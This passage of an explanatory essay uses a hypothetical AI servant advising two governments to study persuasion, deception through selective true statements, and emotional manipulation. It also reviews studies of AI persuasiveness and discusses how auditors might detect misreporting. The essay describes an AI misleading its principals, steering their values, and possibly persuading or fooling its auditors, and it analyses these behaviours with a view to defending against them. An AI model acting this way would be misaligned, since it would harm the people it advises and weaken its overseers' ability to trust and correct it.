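This result describes a limit more than a likely event. It requires governments to vote as if their own vote will decide the matter. A less sophisticated government would consider only what it could learn about the monsoon from a "yes" recommendation, which is almost nothing, and vote no. The persuader also can no longer be sure of winning if each recommendation can depend only on how the project would affect the government that receives it, and all the voters do better under that restriction.

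The best private messages are also easier to compute. In another paper called *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) show that a program can find them efficiently in a simpler model, where each voter cares only about its own choice. They also show that, in the worst case, no program can efficiently find even a rough approximation to the best public announcement. That gives a few governments little protection, because the difficulty comes from large numbers of voters and possible states, and anyone can work out the three-region example by hand. A more practical reason to prefer public messages is that people often share private ones, as *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) notes. Commanders can make a servant's private messages public among themselves by agreeing to share everything they hear about the project.

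Private messages are more dangerous still when the commanders don't know the servant's rule, because a veto may then fail too. Return to the three regions, give every government a veto, and suppose the rain will go to the south. The servant speaks to each government alone:

- It tells the north that the rain will not go to the centre.
- It tells the centre that the rain will not go to the north.
- It tells the south that the rain will not go to the north.

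All three statements are true. Each government sees two regions left, puts its own chance at one half, and consents because it expects to gain 0.05. The project passes unanimously, and two of the three governments lose 1.

A government that knew how the servant chooses which region to name would refuse. The servant always names a losing region other than the listener's own, choosing at random if there are two. It can do this wherever the rain is going, so the message leaves the north's own chance at one in three. (This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant wrongly concludes that the two remaining doors are equally good.) The governments could also have protected themselves by comparing messages, since the first two together rule out every region but the south.

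### Checking what the servant disclosed

The commanders should all receive the same evidence about the project at the same time. The servant can still keep bargaining secrets, such as the most that A would pay. Private sessions would be for prices and worries, and any forecast that came up in one would go to everyone. This rule would have exposed the servant's three private statements about the rain.

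Equal access isn't enough, because B's misleading "go" could have been public, and the announcement that won the majority vote was public. The servant should also disclose what it left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest treating the "truth" in their model as the most informative result the sender could produce, so the sender's choice of report is a choice of how much to blur that result. An investigator can ask the servant for the best forecast it could have made and compare it with the one B received. The servant should also list every model it ran or considered, including those whose results it has to withhold.

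With a complete record of the private messages, the investigator can compare them and ask whether each commander would still have consented after reading them all. A transcript of B's sessions alone could look harmless, as the north's would have.

The commanders should also fix the reporting rule before the servant knows the results, much as medical researchers register a trial. The most useful number to settle is the false "go" rate f, the probability that the servant would say "go" even if the monsoon were going to fail. If the servant always says "go" when the monsoon is safe, B's estimate after hearing "go" should be:

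0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

The estimate is 0.5 if f is 3/7 and about 0.9 if f is 1/20. Auditors could estimate f for B, so that B doesn't have to rely on the servant's figure, by running the reporting procedure on simulated climates in which they know the monsoon fails and counting how often it produces a "go". The count is less reliable if the servant can tell a simulation from a real request, or if real climates differ from the simulated ones.

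B cannot easily enforce such a rule by threatening to refuse anything less than a full report. Alonso and Câmara explain that the same threat fails for voters because, once an informative but incomplete report arrives, a majority may prefer to break the promise and act on it. The minority would then struggle to prove in court that the report wasn't informative enough. A voting rule is much easier to write into a contract, but a veto alone left B with an average result of 0 when it could have had 0.3. A and B could instead agree that B's consent does not count until an outside body has confirmed that the servant followed the registered rule. B then couldn't waive the check when a tempting report arrived.

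### What the checks can miss

An investigator can test for misconduct by asking whether anything the servant left out would have changed B's answer. Omission alone is not misconduct, because the servant has to select what to pass on, and handing over everything could bury the one result that matters. The test requires someone who can search the full evidence, which may mean a competing AI adviser.

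The servant may also have no reporting rule that anyone can write down. Its reports to B will depend on its training and on everything B has said to it, and the developers may in good faith describe a rule that it doesn't follow. Auditors can estimate a false "go" rate from many similar forecasts, but two governments may negotiate over the sky only once, which would give auditors too few cases to estimate a comparable rate.

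If B is wrong about the rule, the 60% limit no longer applies. Suppose B believes the servant always shares its best forecast, but the servant says "go" every time. B then consents every time, 70% of its consents are mistakes, and it loses 0.4 on average, so it would have done better not to listen. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that when persuasion systematically harms people, this suggests those people are not fully rational. But a government that reasons well from a false belief about its servant would suffer the same harm.

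Some departures from perfect rationality make the servant's task harder, so a government that hesitates may be safer than one that trusts its servant too much. Duboscq and de Gournay model receivers who read the evidence correctly but do not always act on it, and who lean towards one choice. By their formula, if B wavers moderately (0.1 on their scale) and leans towards consent enough to say yes three times in four on evenly balanced evidence, the servant can win about 49% of the time. With no lean the figure is 44%, and with an equally strong lean towards refusal it is 41%. All three are below 60% because a wavering B sometimes refuses when the evidence only just favours consent, so the servant has to give it better evidence.

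All these calculations also start from B's estimate of 0.3, which should come from the record of B's original aims, not from one of the servant's briefings.

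## Telling persuasion from manipulation

Suppose none of the checks so far explains why B consented. A paid nothing. The servant gave both governments its best forecast, still a 50% chance of drought, and withheld nothing about the project. B dropped its objection after hearing a speech.

The servant had built a detailed model of how each of B's ministers thinks. It tried thousands of speeches on this model and gave the one most likely to win consent. The speech described a heatwave that had killed elderly people in the prime minister's home town. It was true and relevant, since cooler summers would prevent such deaths. Several ministers wept. B now values cooler summers at 6 instead of 1, so it expects 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 from the project and consents without payment. Judged by B's original aims, the project still has an expected loss of 4.

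This looks like rational persuasion because the ministers heard reasons they could inspect and reject, but it also looks like manipulation because the servant picked those reasons for their effect on these particular ministers. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that would settle which it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, charm and exaggeration, and reviews rival theories of what they have in common.

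### Was the speech manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold the influential view that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that this leaves open what has to be hidden, which could be the goal, the psychological mechanism or the way somebody produced the message. B's ministers knew that the servant wanted their consent and could tell that grief was moving them, but they didn't know about the thousands of rehearsals. So under this definition, the speech is manipulation only if hiding how it was produced is enough.

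The servant could escape even that charge by explaining at the start how it chose the speech, and the speech might work just as well. But manipulation can happen in the open, as it does with guilt trips and nagging. In Klenk's example, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, and buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still want the house more. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, the obvious remedy is to teach victims to spot it, when regulators should be restraining the manipulator. Teaching B would do little good, because B is unlikely to spot what a superintelligence wants to hide.

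The philosopher Alan Strudler describes a narrower version, influence that works only because the person is unaware of it. An investigator could test for this by telling B's ministers how the servant chose the speech and asking whether they still consent. If they withdraw consent, the servant had relied on their ignorance. If they don't, the speech may still have been open manipulation.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, looks instead at the state of mind the influence is meant to produce. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he holds that a manipulator tries to make people violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. For instance, a scammer who poses as a relative in need tries to create a mistaken belief. The speech to B produced no false beliefs, so the question is whether it made the ministers feel more than the deaths warranted.

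They may have felt too little before. If they had never thought about who dies in a heatwave, the figure of 1 was too low and the speech corrected it. But they had heard about drought only as a percentage, and if a story about a failed harvest would have made them weep just as much, the servant had left their feelings out of balance. Someone has to decide how much grief is right, and under the summary above, the standard is the manipulator's own view of the norms. A servant that sincerely thought cooler summers were worth 6 would therefore not be manipulating anyone, even if it was wrong.

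Klenk adds that people can manipulate without intending to trick anybody. A company may let software test many versions of a web page and use whichever sells most. That version may mislead customers even though nobody chose it for that reason. A servant trained to produce agreement could mislead B in the same way.

A third account, which Klenk attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, holds that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation. Sunstein's *Mad Men and Manipulation* (2016) opens with a speech rather like the servant's. In the television series Mad Men, the advertising man Don Draper wins over Kodak's executives by showing slides of his own once-happy family and talking about nostalgia. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) returns to the scene and points out that "nostalgia" means a longing to return home, not the pain of an old wound, as Draper claims.

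Klenk treats an appeal to emotion as a standard way of bypassing deliberation. By that standard, Draper's pitch and the servant's speech are both manipulative, but so is almost any good speech. The ministers also had to reason, because a story about heat deaths wouldn't persuade them unless they saw that the project would prevent such deaths. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation completely, as in popular ideas of subliminal advertising, none of the ten tactics in the encyclopedia would qualify. And some influences that do bypass deliberation are harmless. Klenk points out that people routinely accept the word of a credible source without thinking it through. B can't check the servant's climate models, so it has to take much of what the servant says on trust.

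Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover every case of manipulation, and offers two. He separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong, since a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient into avoiding a serious risk. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons why it is usually wrong. It takes away people's agency, and it displaces the choices of the people affected, who are often the best judges of their own good. The second reason weakens if a superintelligence understands B's interests better than B does. B's complaint would then rest mostly on the first reason, that the decision was B's to make.

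Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to giving good reasons. They choose whatever means will work, and they don't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the listener. On this account, the servant's speech is manipulation even though every word was true, because the servant picked whichever speech scored best on its model of the cabinet.

Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had been trying to reveal reasons. An investigator could have a second system write the speech that would best help B's ministers weigh the project. That speech would probably describe a failed harvest as vividly as the heatwave, and its difference from the servant's speech would be evidence against the servant. A copy of the servant with new instructions might not work as the second system, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found no visible effect from telling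 models how they would be graded. A system with different training would be a better comparison.

Klenk admits that the proposal needs a clearer definition of "revealing reasons" and might make all generative AI count as manipulative. The case where the two speeches are identical is also odd, because the servant's motive would still be bad but it is hard to see what B would have lost. Even so, this account is the most useful of the four to an investigator, because comparing the speeches can expose manipulation even in a speech that is true, relevant and openly persuasive.

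Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't choose a definition. Micah Carroll, who later led the study of Bob and the conspiracy theories, and his co-authors describe four marks that a definition might use, and the problems with measuring each:

| Mark | What to look for | Main difficulty | The speech to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people raises the system's reward | A system may not act on an incentive, and may manipulate without one | Present if the servant earns points for satisfied commanders |
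| Intent | The system acts as if it planned the effect | Its goals and its picture of the world are hard to read | Present, since the servant chose the speech for its predicted effect |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | People may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt a yes | Partial, since B knew about the persuasion but not the rehearsals |
| Harm | The person would have been better off otherwise | Somebody must choose what to compare with | B loses 4 by its original aims and gains 1 by its new ones |

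One way to test for intent is to change what a system's actions lead to and see whether its behaviour adapts. Auditors could alter the servant's model of B so that it predicts stories about heatwaves will annoy the ministers. If the servant then drops the story, it was using the story for its effect. That alone doesn't show manipulation, because a good teacher also drops an example that the class dislikes. A better test would use a project that B will refuse if it understands it well. If the servant then explains the project less clearly, it is not trying to inform B.

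### Counting tactics and measuring changed minds

Developers have started testing for manipulation before there is an agreed definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe Google DeepMind's test of its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails, while harm in the outcome depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the person.

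Each participant discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest read one-sided information cards. Participants then decided whether to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a cause. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

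A second AI model measured the process by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions.

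Using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, where the model was most effective overall, instructing it to manipulate helped only to strengthen opinions that people already leaned towards. The model was least effective on health. Without the instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions, but with them it reversed more opinions than the cards did.

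Individual tactics also gave mixed results. Fewer people changed their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more did when it maligned outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. For example, the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly. Responses in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from online volunteers may not hold for a cabinet.

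The outcome measure can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. A changed mind also isn't a harm in itself. In B's case, an investigator would also have to compare the outcome with B's original aims.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between tactics and effects. They had 1,035 people ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either helpful or harmful. One harmful aim was to make a lonely person dependent on it. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, tracked how far people's beliefs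 had moved, with a correlation of 0.14.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still off by around 20 points on a 100-point scale. Shen and colleagues want safety work to move from detecting tactics to auditing changes in belief. That is fairly practical for a servant with two commanders. B's recorder could ask the ministers for their estimates before and after every session, which would have shown their estimate of the value of cooler summers jumping from 1 to 6 on the day of the speech. The recorder wouldn't know whether the jump was legitimate, but the investigator could start with that day's transcript.

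### How persuasive AI systems are

AI systems may not need tricks to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

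The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers. The debaters also chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuaders | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
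| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI systems without those limits | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards but didn't become significantly more persuasive. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

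The most important comparison is between the last two rows. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

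So a large part of the advantage came from supplying more information. An investigator who searched the transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency would miss this. A dull briefing with hundreds of claims might have moved B as far as the servant's tearful speech did. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

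In a 2025 study in Nature, Lin and colleagues had people talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that they did so through relevant facts and evidence. It also describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Including more facts made the models more persuasive, but tailoring messages to each person's attitudes and background added little.

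That last result suggests that the servant's model of B's ministers might be less useful than it seems. But researchers disagree about this, and Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Months of private sessions with a dozen ministers also give the servant much more to work with than a survey profile of a stranger would.

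Persuading people with information would be harmless if the extra claims simply gave them more good reasons, but Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether they did. Each claim may have added a little weight, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument a given person found convincing. People may also have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is a reaction to volume rather than to reasons. The researchers add that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of objections.

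True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. B's ministers would therefore need someone to check the claims for them, and enough time for the checking.

The two governments could also limit the servant to 50 words every minute and a half, which would give B's advisers a chance to keep up. That limit removed the AI systems' lead in the experiment, but a superintelligent servant would probably choose its 12 claims far better than they did. The limit should also cover the investigator's interviews with the servant, since Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems could persuade the people who audit them.

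In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus, paid in real money. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information was again the main tool.

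### Why laboratory results may overstate the danger

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the opinion questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

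In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought, 2026), Linch argues that the experiments overstate what AI can do outside them. Linch places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships, spreading ideologies and swaying crowds. The donation experiment involved fractions of a pound, so its results may not carry over to larger gifts. Above all, Linch sees much less AI persuasion in the world than one would expect if AI were better at it than professionals.

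Linch admits to relying more on this general impression than on the experiments. The impression is weak evidence, because successful persuasion is often hard to notice. The same article gives a reason to think that experiments understate the danger. GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile of human writers when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of a Reddit debating forum. Researchers from Zurich later used the model secretly on the real forum, where it reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. Its accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethics rules usually keep researchers from using such methods in experiments, but they would not stop a manipulator from using them.

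Simon thinks getting and holding people's attention is much harder than persuading them. One estimate Simon cites, which includes the cost of reaching people, puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform an election. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that it is difficult to get people to hold a sustained 14-minute conversation without paying them.

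These objections are good reasons to stay calm about elections, but they apply much less to the servant. B's ministers have to listen to it, because they command it and need its reports. It can talk to them every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last. It also matters less if the effects fade, since B has to consent only once and the servant can begin spreading particles the next morning.

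Other differences favour B. A government has specialist advisers, and the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Ministers also have far more at stake than survey volunteers and can take months to decide. No experiment has tested an AI on people with as much expertise and as much at stake as a cabinet, so any estimate of the effect on one is a guess.

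### Persuasion that serves the listener

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that superhuman persuasion need not involve manipulation. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find something that really is good for them and show them the evidence. An AI far better than humans at finding such opportunities would be far more persuasive while remaining entirely honest. Binder calls this a lower bound on how persuasive such an AI could be, because it could also use manipulation.

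The comparison is with a market maker, a trader who buys from anyone who wants to sell, sells to anyone who wants to buy, and takes a small cut. Binder's human example is Lyndon Johnson as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The Senate allotted its 203 committee seats mostly by seniority, so many senators held seats that others wanted more. Johnson arranged swaps, and later traded votes, campaign money and other favours. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he had what they wanted.

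If Binder is right, winning B's consent in 99 disputes out of 100 would not be evidence of manipulation, because the servant might just be very good at designing projects that B likes. The investigator would have to examine how the servant won consent, using the means described above, and whether the agreements served B's original aims. The second check matters because the heatwave project really was in B's interest, judged by the values B held after the speech.

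Binder may be too optimistic about how far honesty and persuasiveness go together. The essay relies on an argument and the example of Johnson, who also cajoled and harassed people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims worked about as well as true ones in a single conversation. Telling the truth should help more over many dealings, because B would eventually notice which projects had turned out well.

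A deal can benefit the listener and still be a poor one. If A offered B 4.5 for its consent to the cooling project, the servant could prove with true evidence and no emotional appeals that B would gain by accepting, even though an even split would give B 7. This would be rational persuasion on three of the four philosophical accounts. It might not be on Klenk's if the servant had stopped looking for reasons once it had enough to win consent. An investigator should ask the servant which better deals for B it knew about but did not mention.

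Binder worries mainly about power. An AI that keeps finding good deals gains information, access and a reputation for solving problems, which help it find more deals. Each person may gain from dealing with it and still wish it were less powerful. But anyone who refuses loses the whole benefit and barely slows the AI, because everyone else keeps dealing with it. Competition between AIs might limit this, unless an AI with a small lead could use its gains to extend that lead.

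A and B could get into this position without anybody manipulating them. Suppose the servant needs the files of one more ministry to find each new deal, and each deal is worth more to both governments than the privacy they give up. After 50 deals, both would have gained from every one, judged by their original aims. They might also depend on the servant so heavily that neither could risk using its veto.

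## When a changed preference is still the commander's own

In March, B rated the harm from a drought at 10, but by September it rates it at 1. It still sees a 50% chance of drought, so it now values the cooling project at 1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and consents without payment. In October both governments say they are content. An objector could fairly ask what is wrong with this. A has its cooler planet, B has what it wants, and cancelling the agreement would take that away from both. Only B as it was in March has a grievance, and B no longer thinks that way.

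The objection has force because commanders may rightly change their minds, and B might simply have reconsidered its fears over the summer.

The political theorist Steven Lukes gave the best-known reason for not taking contentment at face value, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Robert Dahl had looked for power in open disputes, by seeing who got their way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added the power to keep a grievance off the agenda. Lukes added a third kind, which stops the grievance from arising. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes him asking whether giving other people the desires you want them to have is not the "supreme exercise of power". *Lukes on power* (2010) explains that people under this kind of power can willingly act against their most basic interests. Lukes thought that even the powerful might not notice it, so A could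 sincerely believe that B came to agree on its own. If he is right, B would be content after a successful use of this power, so B's contentment is no evidence that the servant left B alone.

Jon Elster reached a similar conclusion without assuming a powerful party. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often adjust their wants to fit what they can get, and Elster argued that satisfying such wants is a poor measure of whether a society treats them well. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, because the fox doesn't know it is changing its own wants. B might adapt as the fox did if the servant convinced it that A would eventually cool the planet whatever B did. Caring about drought would then be painful and useless, so B might stop. An investigator could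 remind B that its veto still works and see whether the objection comes back.

The objector can reply to both. If B's own stated wants don't settle what is good for B, someone else has to decide what is. *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) reports this as a main criticism of Lukes, who defined people's interests by hypothetical desires. An investigator who tells a contented B what it would want in other circumstances may be doing what the servant did, by replacing B's judgement with someone else's. The objector can add that every want has a cause. B's dread of drought may come from a famine three generations ago and from how its schools teach that famine, and nobody asked B's permission for either.

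This reply is partly right, because it is not for outsiders to decide how much B should mind a drought. But an investigator can ask how B's figure fell from 10 to 1 without judging which figure is correct. And although every want is influenced by something, some influences may be worse than others.

### Judging a change by how it came about

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann tries to say which influences are worse. She assumes that people's values can change, that some changes are acceptable and others are not, and that AI systems can affect how values develop, increasingly so as the systems improve.

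Ammann, drawing on the philosopher Agnes Callard, argues that values are malleable partly because people often learn to value something by engaging with it before they can see what is good about it. This is also why the result of a change is a bad guide to its legitimacy, and why Ammann judges the process instead. A person who becomes a parent, for example, may come to care about different things, and neither the person beforehand nor the person afterwards is a neutral judge of whether that was an improvement.

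In the essays, three people come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system showed a stream of videos about it. Most people would approve of Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

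By this standard, B's change is legitimate if B decided to re-examine its fear of drought, chose whom to hear from and could have stopped in July, but not if the servant set the direction and wore down B's ability to stop.

An AI system can illegitimately change what people want, for instance by making its predictions about them come true. Ammann imagines an assistant that must guess what its user would like to eat. It can learn the user's tastes, or it can narrow them until the user always wants a burger and fries. A servant whose task is to predict what terms B will accept could likewise do better by making B's preferences simpler. One reader of the essays replied that steering need not make people more predictable, since a system might gain more by making them fickle. The same reader pointed out that even a benevolent developer would face the problem of specifying which changes are legitimate,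 and nobody yet knows how to do that.

The opposite mistake is to block legitimate change. Ammann considers this a harm in its own right, because people who cannot revise their values have lost part of their freedom. The main mechanism in the essays is "value collapse", a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as a number, they start to overlook whatever the number doesn't measure. People at a school that runs on grade averages, for example, may stop noticing curiosity. People normally correct a bad measure when they encounter things it leaves out, but a system that optimises hard for the measure gives them fewer chances to do so.

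The record of B's original aims may be incomplete. It lists a gain of 1 for B from cooler summers and a loss of 10 in a drought. If nobody in B's cabinet thought to mention that village life is organised around the monsoon, the record omits it, and a servant working strictly from the record would never bring it up. An investigator needs the record to detect illegitimate change, but B should still be free to add to it, with a dated note of who proposed the addition and why.

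Ammann admits that the self-determination account is only a starting point, and that Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A servant's private sessions with B would probably be more like Finley's videos than Elsa's cult. B's ministers would attend freely and could leave at any time, but the servant would influence whether they wanted to leave.

The ability to stop also seems to matter less in some cases than Ammann's account implies. Another reader gave the example of a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway is dangerous. Somebody might sensibly commit to a change they cannot interrupt if both their present self and a wiser version of them would approve. Ammann replied that a person may not have a single wiser version, and that nobody knows what it would say. Ammann also conceded that a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would fail the standard,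 however good the result. Ammann accepts such losses because abandoning legitimacy would risk worse ones.

A more basic criticism is that people's deepest values are the ones they don't want to change, so an apparent change of values is usually a change of view about means. B may still want its people to be safe and fed, and have changed only its opinion of how a drought affects them. That would make B's case easier to judge, because an investigator could ask what evidence supported the new opinion. But the reader who made this criticism also conceded that people don't reliably distinguish their deepest values from the rest, and a cabinet of a dozen ministers is unlikely to do better.

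A government also has no single self that determines what it wants. Suppose an election in July replaces half of B's ministers with people who never feared drought much. No individual has changed their mind, yet B's figure falls from 10 to 1. B has decided this for itself by the standards of its own constitution, and the servant should respect it. But if the servant wrote the briefings that voters read before the election, the investigator has to repeat the whole inquiry with the voters.

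### Four tests of B's new value

An investigator needs a more definite test than self-determination. One is to ask whether B approves, but the answer depends on whether B is asked before or after the change, and on what B is asked to approve.

B's ministers could end the summer with a drought cost of 1 in two ways. They might visit farming families, argue among themselves, and conclude that they had been treating a lost harvest as a national humiliation. Or the servant might play on their loyalties until worrying about drought feels like betraying the country.

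| Test | B reconsidered by itself | The servant manipulated B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in March approves of the new value | Fails | Fails | Counts honest changes of mind as damage |
| B in October approves of the new value | Passes | Passes | The servant can produce the approval |
| B approves of the process, both beforehand and afterwards | Passes | Fails, if B knew enough to exclude the method | B cannot foresee a superintelligence's methods |
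| B would have reached the new value by undisturbed reflection | Passes | Passes, if B would have got there anyway | Nobody can observe that reflection |

One test is whether B's earlier self would have approved of the change. If the investigator had asked B in March whether a drought would cost only 1, B would have said no in either version. The test protects B from manipulation, but only by keeping its preferences fixed, and the formal objectives that rely on a person's initial wants have the same fault. The earlier self can also approve too readily. Some people would agree in advance to almost any change if offered enough in return, without understanding what they would become.

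A changed preference might count as the commander's own if the commander approves of the change afterward. This test is based on the contentment objection, and it fails where the investigator most needs it, because a servant that can change how much B minds a drought can probably also change how B feels about having changed.

Suppose the investigator initially thinks that honest reflection and manipulation are equally likely, and that B would endorse an honest change 90% of the time. If a clumsy manipulator gets B's endorsement only 40% of the time, then that endorsement lowers the probability of manipulation from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If the servant also manipulates B's judgment of the change, and gets the endorsement 95% of the time, the probability becomes 0.95/(0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%. B's endorsement then provides almost no evidence either way, and asking B whether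 it approves of its own endorsement would not help, because the servant could have manipulated that answer too.

Disapproval is more informative than approval. If B reads the transcripts in October and is appalled, the servant has at least failed to make B content, and the investigator has a witness. But the more skilful the servant, the less often this will happen.

**Approval of the process before and after.** Before the sessions begin, B says which methods it accepts, without knowing where they will lead. It might allow open briefings, visits to farmers and arguments from both sides, and rule out appeals to loyalty. Afterwards, B reads the full record and says whether the servant kept to the list. This test distinguishes the two summers. Its first half is sound even against a superintelligence, because B gives that approval before the servant has had any chance to influence B.

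The list is the test's weak point. If B permits "anything that helps us think clearly", almost everything passes, and if it names particular methods, the servant may find one that nobody thought to exclude. The test also doesn't help with unplanned changes. A minister who loses a brother in a heatwave may come to value cooler summers more, and although no earlier approval covers that change, it is surely the minister's own. So failing this test should count heavily against changes the servant caused, but not against changes with other causes.

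**What B would want after undisturbed reflection.** Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version of this test, "coherent extrapolated volition", in 2004. A superintelligence would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He meant it for humanity as a whole, and wanted the system to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Applied to B alone, the test is whether B would have come to put the cost of drought at 1 if it had understood the matter fully and nobody had steered it.

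This is an attractive answer to the objector, because it puts B's own better judgement above an outsider's. It also allows for growth, which approval by the earlier self does not. But the test depends only on where B ends up, not on how it got there. If reflection would have led B to 1 anyway, a servant that brought B there by playing on its loyalties passes, although B never had the chance to decide. Reflection may also have no single outcome. A cabinet that heard first from farmers might settle on 8, and one that heard first from doctors might settle on 2. And since nobody can observe the reflection, somebody has to predict it. The servant is best able to do so, but it would then be judging its own conduct.

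Extrapolation might not end the dispute, either. Forethought doubts that careful thought would lead people with different starting points to agree. If A and B still disagreed after ideal reflection, Yudkowsky's proposal would give the servant no shared wish to act on.

Approval of the process is the most usable of the four, mainly because it is the only one that considers B's judgement from before the servant's influence without letting that judgement veto all change. An investigator could use the others as supporting evidence. If B later objects, or if an independent estimate finds that reflection would have led B to a quite different preference, that is a good reason to examine the summer's transcripts more closely.

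### Five minutes with a chatbot

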